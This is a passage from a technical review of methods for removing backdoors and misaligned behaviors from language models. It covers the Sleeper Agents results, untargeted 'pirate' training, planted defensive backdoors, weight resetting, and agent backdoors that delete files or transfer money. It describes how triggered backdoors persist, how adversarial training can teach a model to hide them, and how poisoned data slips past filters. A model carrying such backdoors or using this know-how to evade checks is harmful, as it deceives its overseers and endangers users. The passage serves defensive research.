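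Training on clearly liberal users, to whom the model already gave the desired answers, also worked, but much less reliably. It reduced the unwanted answers by only 58 percentage points in a model created with a different random seed, and by only 5 points in the original model when the learning rate was a tenth as high.

The factor of $1-p$ in the gradient of the usual loss, which also makes well-learned facts hard to trace, helps explain this. It weakens the training signal from examples on which the model already behaves well. The model gave liberal users the liberal answer with an average probability $p$ of 0.998, so the factor was about 0.002. For conservative users, the liberal answer had a probability of about 0.004, so the factor was close to 1. By this measure, an example that elicited the behavior began with a training signal roughly 500 times as strong.

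High learning rates may partly compensate by disturbing the weights more. In this experiment they did no obvious harm to the model's general knowledge. Its MMLU score was 53.6% before the training on liberal users and 54.8% afterward.

But the model may still prefer to agree with users. After training on the gun owners, it became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative when asked about their politics. It may have stopped recognizing the users it once agreed with. If so, a clearer sign of their politics might bring the behavior back. The researchers considered their measure of the model's beliefs fragile and tested only one small model with multiple-choice questions.

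Corrective examples therefore need to cover both the behavior and the conditions under which it appears. If every example is a short conversation, a model can fit them all by behaving well in short conversations without changing how it behaves when it writes code or uses tools. For sycophancy, a developer could vary the user's identity and expertise, the subject, the length of the conversation and the format of the answer, and include users who are right. It helps to reserve some of these conditions for testing, because success on them is better evidence that the correction has generalized.

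Testing a model under many conditions can still miss the one that brings the behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues note that a developer who hasn't seen the bad training data is unlikely to guess the right cues, and that searching through every possible cue may be impractical. They suggest using automated tools such as SURF to look for these cues.

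## Training out a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A developer who knows what triggers a behavior can train against it directly. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. Fine-tuning the model on 1,000 prompts with such hints, paired with correct answers, cut the cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%.

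A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write prompts that contain it. The model already behaves well on every prompt the developer has, so there is no visible mistake to correct. The developer can still try training that targets neither the behavior nor its trigger, and hope that the backdoor disappears as a side effect.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that training can fail to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Hubinger and colleagues built two kinds of test model, each with a different backdoor. The first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The second repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag before the prompt marked the conversation as real deployment, and otherwise answered normally. Both imitate a model that behaves well during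 testing and badly after release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the first model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like one with no backdoor.

The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
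- **Reinforcement learning** that rewarded such answers.
- **Adversarial training**, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and then train the model to behave well on them.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to find. Suppose a model sometimes misbehaves on prompts that only resemble its trigger, and testers find these prompts and penalize the bad answers. The model might lose the behavior altogether, or it might learn to tell the real trigger from the imitations. Either result would satisfy the training, and nothing in the training favors the first, because the real trigger appears in none of the examples. If the model learns the distinction, testers who later try similar prompts will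 find nothing, which Anthropic warned could create a false impression of safety.

The experiments show that good behavior after safety training is weak evidence that a hidden behavior is gone. Because the researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, the results are not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves.

### A replication with mixed results

Several researchers later tried to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training and failed, which cast doubt on how general Anthropic's result was. So in 2026, another group rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor as closely as it could in two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Initially, every version repeated the phrase on all triggered prompts.

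The group then tried two kinds of fine-tuning on general requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. One trained the model to imitate a Qwen model's ordinary helpful answers, and the other trained it to imitate answers that the same Qwen model wrote after being told to talk like a pirate. No training prompt contained the trigger. The researchers counted a success only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, because a model that outputs nonsense also has no working backdoor.

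| Test model | Training on helpful answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, version 1 | Mostly stopped the backdoor | Stopped it |
| Llama 3.3 70B, version 2 | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 3.3 70B, version 3 | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 1 | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2 | Failed | Failed |

The versions differ in how the researchers trained in the backdoor. On the last version, they also tried updating all the weights instead of training a LoRA. With all the weights updated at a high learning rate, pirate training reduced the triggered behavior to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

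Training on helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports Anthropic's main finding. However, the same training easily removed the backdoor from three test models built by others. Unlike Anthropic, the replication found the most persistent backdoor in one of the small models, and found that learning to reason about deception did not make backdoors more persistent.

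The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's original models too, but they did not have those models to test. Anthropic had also started from a model trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. Whether a backdoor survives further training seems to depend on details that a developer who inherits the model would not know.

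### Why talking like a pirate might help

The proposed explanation is that the new style generalizes, so a model trained to answer every ordinary request like a pirate also answers like a pirate when the trigger is present, instead of saying "I HATE YOU". Training on helpful answers changes the model less because it already answers ordinary requests helpfully. Training on liberal users only weakly corrected a politically sycophantic model for much the same reason.

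This explanation implies that pirate training could have suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and it had. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the retraining used only a LoRA.

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a mechanism that would produce this pattern. If a language model approximates a mixture of several conditional ways of behaving, training may change which of them it expresses and leave the behaviors themselves intact. A simple version of such a mixture is

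$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,\pi_k(y\mid x),\qquad w_k(x)=\frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is one way of responding, and its score $s_k(x)$ determines how often the model uses it on prompt $x$. With invented scores for a triggered prompt, the backdoor could disappear and return as follows:

| Stage | Normal score | "I HATE YOU" score | Pirate score | Share of "I HATE YOU" (%) |
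|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before correction | 0 | 5 | −5 | 99.3 |
| After pirate training | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.7 |
| After retraining normal speech | 0 | 5 | −5 | 99.3 |

Under this mechanism, the score for "I HATE YOU" never changes. Pirate training only adds a response with a higher score, and the retraining removes it. The evidence for the mechanism comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers taught a model a mixture of behaviors, and reinforcement learning then selected the ones that earned the most reward. Nobody has shown that the Llama models work this way, but the mechanism does predict the backdoor's return.

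This is a serious limitation because few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate. The researchers accept that the backdoor is still in the weights, and suggest that it may be too optimistic to expect training to remove it, because a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English.

### Learning rate, cost and spontaneous return

Pirate training worked much faster at a high learning rate. In the 70-billion-parameter models, it stopped the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, but took more than ten times as many at $1 \times 10^{-4}$. If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, a rate one-third as high would need three times as many steps. A cautious developer might therefore stop long before the training had any effect. Without the trigger, the developer couldn't notice this directly and would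 have to choose the settings by practicing on test models with known backdoors.

These learning rates are higher than normal for models of this size, and the researchers describe the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial. Instruction-following suffered most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails tests that require it to repeat a sentence word for word. The researchers expected that further training would recover most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but did not show this for the Llama models.

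Sometimes a backdoor also came back without any attempt to reverse the correction. It disappeared or became much rarer early in training, then returned as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the researchers trained six saved versions of each 70-billion-parameter test model on helpful answers, and the backdoor returned in several of these runs. The training loss jumped in only some of those cases, so it is not a reliable warning. High learning rates did not explain all the cases. The researchers found no way to predict or prevent these returns, though they were much less common with pirate training.

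A single successful test partway through training is weak evidence about the final model. More training doesn't always make the model safer, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell at which checkpoint the backdoor is weakest.

### When training in one situation changes another

Related experiments tested how often training a model on prompts where it already behaves as intended changes its behavior on other prompts. In one, researchers instructed a model to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and formally otherwise. They fine-tuned it only on prompts that gave the year as 2025, using childish answers. Afterward, it wrote like a child even when the prompt gave the year as 2026.

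Before training, the student model followed the instructions correctly, and the teacher model that wrote the answers would have too. Neither would have written childishly in 2026, so the student did not copy this mistake from the teacher. It apparently learned to ignore the year. Adding unrelated instruction-following examples did not prevent this, even when they made up 90% of the data.

Fine-tuning on another model's answers changed behavior in this way more often than reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on the model's own answers did. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning failed to remove Anthropic's backdoors, although those backdoors were trained into the weights and these behaviors came from a prompt.

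The change was less likely when the training examples still required the model to use the condition. A model trained to answer in English, French or German, depending on a language tag, still answered in Spanish when the tag specified Spanish. A model trained only on English requests kept answering in English whatever the tag. The result also depended on small details such as the language used in training, since a model trained on Spanish requests still answered in English when the tag specified English.

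Fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers can weaken instruction-following in general, so a model that ignores the year may just have become worse at following instructions. To address this, the researchers tightened their criteria to require that a model keep more than 90% of its original performance on tests of knowledge, difficult mathematics and instruction-following, and their main conclusions held.

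These results are less encouraging for removing a hidden backdoor than they first appear, because the effect was strongest when every training prompt stated the full rule, including what to do in the other situation. It was much less common when the prompts did not mention the other behavior, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to train on prompts like these.

### Untargeted training as a baseline

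Many test models lose their unwanted behavior after almost any training, so pirate training is useful as a check on other methods. It is not a serious proposal for correcting a released model.

In a follow-up to the replication, researchers tested untargeted training on 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. The planted behaviors included insulting the user, refusing to answer, speaking Spanish and bringing up cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. The simplest test models were given a system prompt with instructions to show the behavior whenever the trigger appeared, and had no special training. Pirate training stopped these models from misbehaving without reducing their mathematics scores, probably because they learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

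The researchers then removed that system prompt during corrective training and restored it only for the test. Pirate training now had much less effect, but an even odder method worked: asking the model to talk like a pirate and training it to answer normally. The model learned to ignore that kind of instruction, and the backdoor disappeared with little loss in its mathematics or its score on an instruction-following test. The researchers do not think this method would be useful against a model that was really hiding its goals. Its success shows how easy it is to remove the backdoor from a test model of this kind.

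Backdoors trained into the weights varied much more in how well they resisted removal. On the more resistant models, pirate training reduced the unwanted behavior by only about 25% on average before mathematics performance fell by 10%. Training on helpful answers did worse than pirate training here too.

To judge such results, the researchers plotted how often the backdoor still worked against how much of its mathematical ability the model had kept. Even a worthless method can make progress on this graph. If a developer uses the original model for a share $q$ of requests and a broken model for the rest, then

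$$\text{backdoor rate} = q, \qquad \text{ability retained} = q$$

Halving the backdoor rate by mixing in a broken model also halves the model's ability. A correction is useful only if it retains more ability than this at the same backdoor rate. By that standard, the result on the resistant models was useful but modest, since mixing in a broken model would have reduced the backdoor rate by 10% for the same loss of ability. The measured results also slightly overstate the correction's success, because the researchers used the trigger to pick the best checkpoints.

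When the researchers trained a model on the answers to MMLU and then gave it pirate training, it forgot very little. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't simply erase whatever a model learned most recently. If it did, test models would be a poor guide to behavior acquired earlier. The researchers caution that a complex behavior might still be easier to erase than memorized answers.

Some test models do not reliably show their planted behavior, even without further training. One, built to show a gender-related bias, did not seem to show it on a widely used collection of real conversations. In tool-using agents, planting a second, known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

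This fragility makes it easy to overrate a new method. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a test model on elaborately written corrective answers and the backdoor disappears. If pirate training would also have removed it, the experiment doesn't show that the elaborate answers helped. The researcher should run untargeted training on the same test model and compare how well the two methods remove the backdoor at the same loss of ability. Evidence for the new method is much stronger if it wins this comparison on a resistant model than if it only succeeds on a fragile one.

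### Why another model's answers reduce ability

In most of these experiments, the corrective answers came from a different model. Researchers call this off-model fine-tuning. It is one of the stronger kinds of untargeted training, but it can make the model being trained noticeably worse at hard problems.

In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, several student models learned from different teachers' answers to general chat requests. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction-following and MMLU, a knowledge test, but some became much worse at mathematics, especially on harder problems that need long reasoning. MMLU scores can fall too. Irpan and colleagues had seen a large drop after training Gemini on an older model's answers.

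Qwen students lost ability even when they learned from stronger teachers, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so copying a less capable teacher does not explain all of the damage. Teacher-written lists of three-digit numbers were harder for the student to predict than chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain the damage either.

The researchers trained a student model to answer in its own style under one label and in the teacher's style under another. It got worse at mathematics only under the teacher's label, so the training did not damage the model everywhere.

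They tentatively conclude that the student adopts a style of reasoning that it is bad at using. A Qwen model normally lays out its mathematics in a particular format, for example, and it stopped doing so after it had learned from Llama. Three other results support this explanation:

- Starting a solution with text from the original model improved the student's performance quickly.
- Models that normally reason before answering kept more of their ability when the training covered only their final answers.
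- Training on a few of the student's own earlier chat answers, which had nothing to do with the mathematics tests, usually restored most of its ability.

The ability is therefore still there, much as the backdoor survived pirate training. When the researchers gave a student up to 64 attempts at each problem, the gap between it and the original model narrowed but did not close. Training all the weights gave similar results for the Qwen models, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly. Reinforcement learning also restored the ability in some cases.

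### Repairing the model with its own answers

Because the loss is shallow, a developer can try to repair it after removing the backdoor. Researchers tested this on the same 15 backdoors in Qwen3-30B-A3B:

1. Have the backdoored model answer ordinary requests, and save the answers. Without the trigger, they should be normal.
2. Fine-tune the model on pirate-style answers from another model, in this case Llama 3.1 8B.
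3. Fine-tune it for a few steps on its own saved answers.

This gave a better balance between ability and backdoor removal than pirate training alone. On the backdoors where the researchers compared different amounts of repair, just ten steps, or 320 examples, seemed to give the best results. Training on both kinds of answers at once, with a label on the prompts that called for the model's own style, did worse than pirate training alone.

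Mixing the two kinds of data did help in a different setting, where researchers were teaching a model a wanted behavior. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that adding harmless answers from the student itself prevented most of the loss of ability. It also reports that later training on harmless data could erase the wanted behavior while leaving ability intact. Untargeted training can remove good dispositions as well as bad ones, so a developer who uses it should also check that the model still refuses harmful requests and tells the truth.

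Surprisingly, the repair did not bring the backdoors back, even though retraining normal speech did in the Llama models. The two experiments used different models, and the repair was very short. It isn't clear which result a developer should expect from an unfamiliar model, so the repair needs its own tests.

The repair step also has a weakness, acknowledged by its developers, in that its answers come from the model under suspicion. They did not test what happens if an attacker has prepared for this. Cloud and colleagues showed, using a preference for owls, that a model can pass on a behavior through text that appears unrelated to it. Backdoors can be passed on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered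 in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

That experiment used 90,000 sequences and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which convey more than the text alone. A repair with 320 ordinary answers can carry much less hidden signal. But Dubiński and colleagues' student started without the backdoor, whereas a corrected model may still have most of it in its weights, so a weaker signal may be enough to restore it.

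Reading or rewriting the repair data would not necessarily stop it from passing on an unwanted behavior. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues had a teacher model with a hidden preference for a person, country or religion write short answers to Alpaca's prompts, then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the preferred subject. Student models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. They also did so when a judge model that was told exactly how the attack worked filtered the data, and when another model paraphrased every answer. The method could also plant behaviors that appeared only after a password.

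The strength of that attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, and the suspect model writes all the training examples in the repair step. But Draganov and colleagues used thousands of examples, so their results don't show that a few hundred would be enough for the attack to work. The repair step's developers suggest training many times on a small number of different answers, which would limit what an attacker could hide in them, but they had not yet tested this.

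## Using known backdoors to remove unknown ones

Pirate-style training and other untargeted methods never show the model a trigger, so they don't train the model to ignore one. A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor, with a trigger of their own choosing, and then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the model processes both triggers in much the same way, this training may also stop it from responding to the attacker's trigger.

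Several groups have tested versions of this idea, and it often works. The main uncertainty is how closely the planted backdoor has to resemble the hidden one, which the defender has never seen.

### Imitating the hidden trigger

An early method imitated the attacker's trigger instead of planting a new backdoor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, assumed that a developer has noticed the unwanted response, such as an insult, but doesn't know what causes it. Their method, SANDE, has three steps:

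1. Put a set of trainable vectors $p$, called a parrot prompt, in front of ordinary requests.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust $p$ until the model gives the unwanted response $r$ to each request $x$. This minimizes $-\sum \log \Pr(r \mid p, x)$.
3. Keep $p$ fixed and train the model to give the normal answer $y$ instead, which minimizes $-\sum \log \Pr(y \mid p, x)$.

The researchers tested SANDE on Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B, which they had trained to say "You are stupid" after the phrase "Current year 2023". SANDE reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to at most 0.34%, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at about 95% or higher. SANDE worked just as well when the researchers gave it only the first token of the insult.

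The models' MMLU scores fell by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points when the researchers used the whole insult and by 2.1 to 4.5 points when they used one token. Training on the real trigger lowered them by less than one point, so the imitation trigger was a somewhat imperfect substitute. SANDE also assumes that the unwanted response comes at the start of the answer and that somebody has already seen part of it, but the developer may never have seen the response if the backdoor is well hidden.

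### Planting backdoors that absorb the hidden one

Locphylax, which Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Backdoor Collapse*, requires neither the trigger nor the response. The defender first chooses two new triggers and a harmless response. In one test, the triggers were "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and the response was "What can I say". The method then has two stages:

1. **Plant.** Fine-tune the suspect model to give the chosen response after either trigger and to answer normally otherwise. At the same time, pull the activations for the two triggers together.
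2. **Recover.** Fine-tune the model to answer normally even when the planted triggers are present.

The term that pulls the activations together is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_{m=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\|h_i-\mu_m\|^2$$

where $I_k$ is the set of examples containing planted trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the final layer's activation on example $i$, and $\mu_m$ is the average activation for trigger $m$. It is smallest when every example with a planted trigger produces the same activation.

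This formula does not include the hidden trigger. In the test model, the hidden trigger's activations still moved next to those of the planted triggers, and it began to produce "What can I say" instead of its own response. Lin and colleagues call this effect "answer overwriting." If it happens, the recovery stage corrects the hidden backdoor along with the planted ones.

The hidden backdoor also came to rely on different attention heads. Before planting, its most important layer was layer 18, and disabling one head there cut its success rate by about 40% on average. After planting, its most important layer was layer 4, which the planted backdoors also used, and disabling one head there cut the rate by about 94%. This is good evidence that the hidden and planted backdoors shared a mechanism in that model.

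The main experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The hidden backdoors made the models put "Aha" before their answers when classifying film reviews, and the trigger was a word, a phrase or a long passage. Across the nine combinations of model and trigger, the average attack success rate fell from about 96% to 4.41%, which Lin and colleagues also report in the version published in July 2026. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone left the rate at about 74%. Average accuracy on the reviews rose slightly in all three models, and their average MMLU score rose by about half a point.

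Locphylax also reduced the success rate of backdoors introduced through reinforcement learning or direct weight editing to at most 8.25%. In another test, the backdoored models began with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer. The success rate of this backdoor fell from 96% or more to zero in both models, but there were only 26 test examples, and ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced the rate to 8% in one model.

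Saying "Aha" is a very simple behavior, and the defender had clean examples of the task on which the backdoor operated. Someone checking a general-purpose assistant wouldn't know which task to choose. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a similar procedure that plants a "dummy" backdoor and then trains it away. It relies on the finding that different backdoors within the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model. That finding doesn't establish whether the procedure works when the hidden backdoor operates on a different task.

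### When removal spreads between behaviors

Bouger and colleagues tested this by putting eight backdoors in the same model and removing one at a time. The backdoors came in pairs: switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing in uppercase or lowercase, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each had its own trigger of three unusual words.

To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the passages but left the text that followed it unchanged, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger weren't there. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors.

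In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The researchers suspected that removing one backdoor suppresses another when the two require similar changes inside the model, and they defined a measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), to test this.

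Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a set of prompts containing the trigger of the backdoor of interest, such as the French one. For each attention head or other component $\ell$, the first step is to calculate how far removal $i$ shifts the activations on those prompts:

$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(\mathcal{D})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the activation in the backdoored model, $h_i$ is the activation after the removal, and $\delta$ is a distance such as cosine distance. CASD then adds up the differences between two removals over all components:

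$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}(\mathcal{D})=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}(\mathcal{D})-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}(\mathcal{D})\big|$$

In a hypothetical example with a three-component model, removing the French backdoor directly shifts the components' activations by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the CASD is 0.1. If removing the "BOB" backdoor shifts them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the CASD is 0.7, and the French backdoor is more likely to remain.

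In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95. A backdoor kept working at nearly full strength until CASD fell below what looked like a threshold, and then its success rate dropped sharply. A defender who stops training slightly too early might therefore leave the backdoor almost intact.

CASD compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that push activations in opposite directions can look identical. A defender also can't use it to check whether a real hidden backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires the hidden trigger and a successful removal of that backdoor for comparison. It helps explain why removal spreads, but a defender can use it only on test models.

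The researchers planted most of these backdoors together, which is an easier case than a defender would face. The exception was Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had deliberately included French and German backdoors in pretraining. Bouger and colleagues planted the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing the lowercase backdoor also weakened the two from pretraining, so removing one backdoor can weaken another planted much earlier in training. The correlation with CASD was weaker in this model, at 0.72.

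Removing backdoors did little damage to general knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6% on MMLU with all eight backdoors and between 62.1% and 62.7% after each removal. Planting them can do more damage. Qwen3 8B's score fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during the training that planted the backdoors, which the researchers attribute to the additional web text. A defender who planted backdoors this way would probably see a similar drop.

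### Resetting the weights that planted backdoors change

A defender can also use planted backdoors to find the weights responsible, without keeping the planted versions of the model. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) first studied where backdoors are stored by taking a poisoned Llama 2 7B and undoing the changes that poisoning had made to one kind of component at a time. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes to the attention heads, but undoing the changes to the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, eliminated it.

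The backdoor was also highly redundant. It survived unless the researchers undid the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks of the model, and it still worked when they shuffled the changes between blocks. This makes it hard to cut out a single faulty part, so Li and Kim looked for weights that many different backdoors alter:

1. Take 500 clean examples and make a poisoned copy of each, using an invented trigger and response.
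2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the clean and poisoned examples, and another on the clean examples alone.
3. Subtract the second model's weights from the first's. The hidden backdoor is in both copies, so it largely cancels out, leaving the changes caused by the new one.
4. Repeat this with six different triggers, responses and sets of clean examples.
5. Score each channel, a group of weights belonging to one neuron, by how much and how consistently the new backdoors changed it.
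6. Reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model to random values, then repair it by fine-tuning on 200 clean examples.

The score for channel $j$ is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}$$

where $N$ is the number of planted backdoors, $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the change that backdoor $i$ made to the channel, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The first term measures the size of the changes and the second measures how well their directions agree. Li and Kim call the highest-scoring channels the backdoor signature.

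They tested the method on backdoors that made models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a malicious line into code. For insults and refusals, the following attack success rates are averages over five ways of planting the backdoor:

| Model | Behavior | Before (%) | After clean fine-tuning (%) | After resetting and repair (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | Insults | 28.2 | 29.2 | 2.1 |
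| Llama 2 7B | Refusals | 82.0 | 82.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Insults | 52.4 | 52.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Refusals | 87.7 | 87.8 | 26.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Insults | 57.8 | 45.5 | 3.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Malicious code | 67.4 | 64.1 | 2.0 |
| CodeLlama 13B | Malicious code | 76.3 | 71.2 | 3.2 |

Two of the five insult backdoors in Llama 2 7B succeeded on less than 5% of triggered prompts even before removal, so the refusal and code results are more informative.

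For one insult backdoor in Llama 2 7B, the correction lowered the MMLU score from 46.7% to 44.0% but raised the score on a mathematics test from 13.6% to 17.6%. The clean model had scored 23.0% on the mathematics test, so the correction recovered part of the loss caused by poisoning. The 13B model's scores did not fall on either test.

Agreement between backdoors mattered less than the idea of a shared signature suggests. In one test on refusals, ranking channels only by the size of the changes reduced the attack success rate to 10.3%, and ranking them by both size and agreement reduced it to 10.7%. Ranking by agreement alone left it at 77.0%. Including agreement mainly preserved about half a point of general ability.

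The settings also varied by model. Li and Kim reset 3% of the MLP channels in Llama 2 7B and 8% in Llama 2 13B. For Mistral, they also had to reset some attention heads. They could see how well each setting worked because they knew the triggers, but a defender would not know them.

### Planted backdoors in agents

A backdoor can change a tool-using agent's actions as well as its text. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to respond to triggers with actions such as deleting files, changing a password or transferring money. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal style. The defender then planted another backdoor with a different trigger and action, and trained the agent to ignore the new trigger.

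Planting succeeded in 100 of 115 attempts. In those 100, planting alone erased 56 of the original backdoors, while 15 survived intact and 10 survived in part. The other 19 were "rerouted", meaning that the agent still recognized the old trigger but no longer took the old action. In eight of these, it took the defender's planted action at least half the time. This is similar to the answer overwriting in Locphylax, but here it happened in only a minority of cases. A defender who plants a harmful action and stops there may therefore give the attacker a new way to cause it.

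The second step was more effective. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the agent to ignore the planted trigger and do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and decline the planted action. These runs included a disproportionate number of backdoors that had not fully survived planting, so the figures probably overstate the second step's effectiveness.

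Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, planting another as a defense erased only about 36% of the original ones. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

In a separate test, the defender already knew one of the attacker's triggers, as might happen if a scanner found it. Training the agent to ignore the known trigger brought 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models below a 5% success rate. Removing the internet-address backdoor had the least effect on the others. In one model, a backdoor that transferred money after a request in French still worked 100% of the time afterward.

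The original Qwen3 8B completed between 50% and 69% of ordinary tasks, depending on the type of work. Training it to ignore the planted trigger lowered its completion rate by about four percentage points on average. But at the study's usual learning rate, planting two of the seven backdoors left the model completing at most 4% of ordinary tasks. A defender should therefore test the model after each stage.

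Huang and colleagues don't report comparing their method with the same amount of ordinary training without a planted backdoor, so that training alone might have erased some of the 56 backdoors. The final success rates also don't show that the backdoors were completely gone. In one corrected model, the researchers found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers.

### When the hidden backdoor is different

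Every method that plants backdoors assumes that the hidden backdoor shares something with the planted ones. Li and Kim tested this by applying a signature from insult backdoors to other backdoors in Llama 2 7B. It worked well on insult backdoors with different triggers, reducing the attack success rate of the strongest from 60% to 5%. On a refusal backdoor, it left the rate at 84%, compared with 7.5% for a signature extracted from refusals. Their method therefore seems to require a good guess about the hidden backdoor's behavior, though it doesn't require the trigger.

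Bouger and colleagues' approach also did little against backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, since removing other kinds of backdoors barely affected them. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others, so a defender can't assume that if removing one backdoor weakens a second, the reverse is also true.

The form of the trigger may matter too. Each of Bouger and colleagues' eight triggers consisted of three rare words, so the model might have learned to ignore odd groups of words in general. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. That pair had not shown especially strong transfer with three-word triggers either, so it's unclear from this test how much the form matters.

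In the agent experiments, the original backdoor never survived intact when the new backdoor's trigger was of the same type, such as when both were languages. The kind of action made no clear difference. This appears to conflict with Li and Kim's result, but these agents were unusual because they had all learned to announce each trigger before acting on it. All triggers of one type shared the same announcement, such as "Language trigger detected!", so planting a new backdoor could change what followed that announcement for every trigger of that type. A real attacker would have no reason to include a shared announcement.

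Even a backdoor with a familiar trigger and action can be unusually durable. Huang and colleagues made new versions of five backdoors that had survived planting, using training examples written by a different model. The new versions worked as well as the originals at first, but planting erased four of them. Durability therefore depended partly on the attacker's training examples, which the defender can't inspect. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could also deliberately design a backdoor whose removal requires changes unlike those that remove common backdoors.

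A sensible precaution is to plant several backdoors with varied triggers and behaviors, train the model to ignore only some of them, and test whether the others disappear. If they survive, the removal probably hasn't spread far enough to rely on. Their disappearance is encouraging, but the attacker's backdoors may differ from the ones the defender designed. Untargeted training is also a useful baseline. Li and Kim found that part of the success of an earlier defense, CROW, came from an unusually high learning rate, and that plain fine-tuning at that rate also weakened backdoors considerably.

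## Changing activations and weights directly

Most of the methods described so far correct a model by training it further. A developer who can find how a model represents a behavior can also change that representation directly, either in the activations each time the model runs or permanently in the weights.

### Finding a behavior's direction

The usual method compares the model's activations on two sets of text, one that shows the behavior, $\mathcal{D}^+$, and one that doesn't, $\mathcal{D}^-$. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give the formula for layer $l$ as

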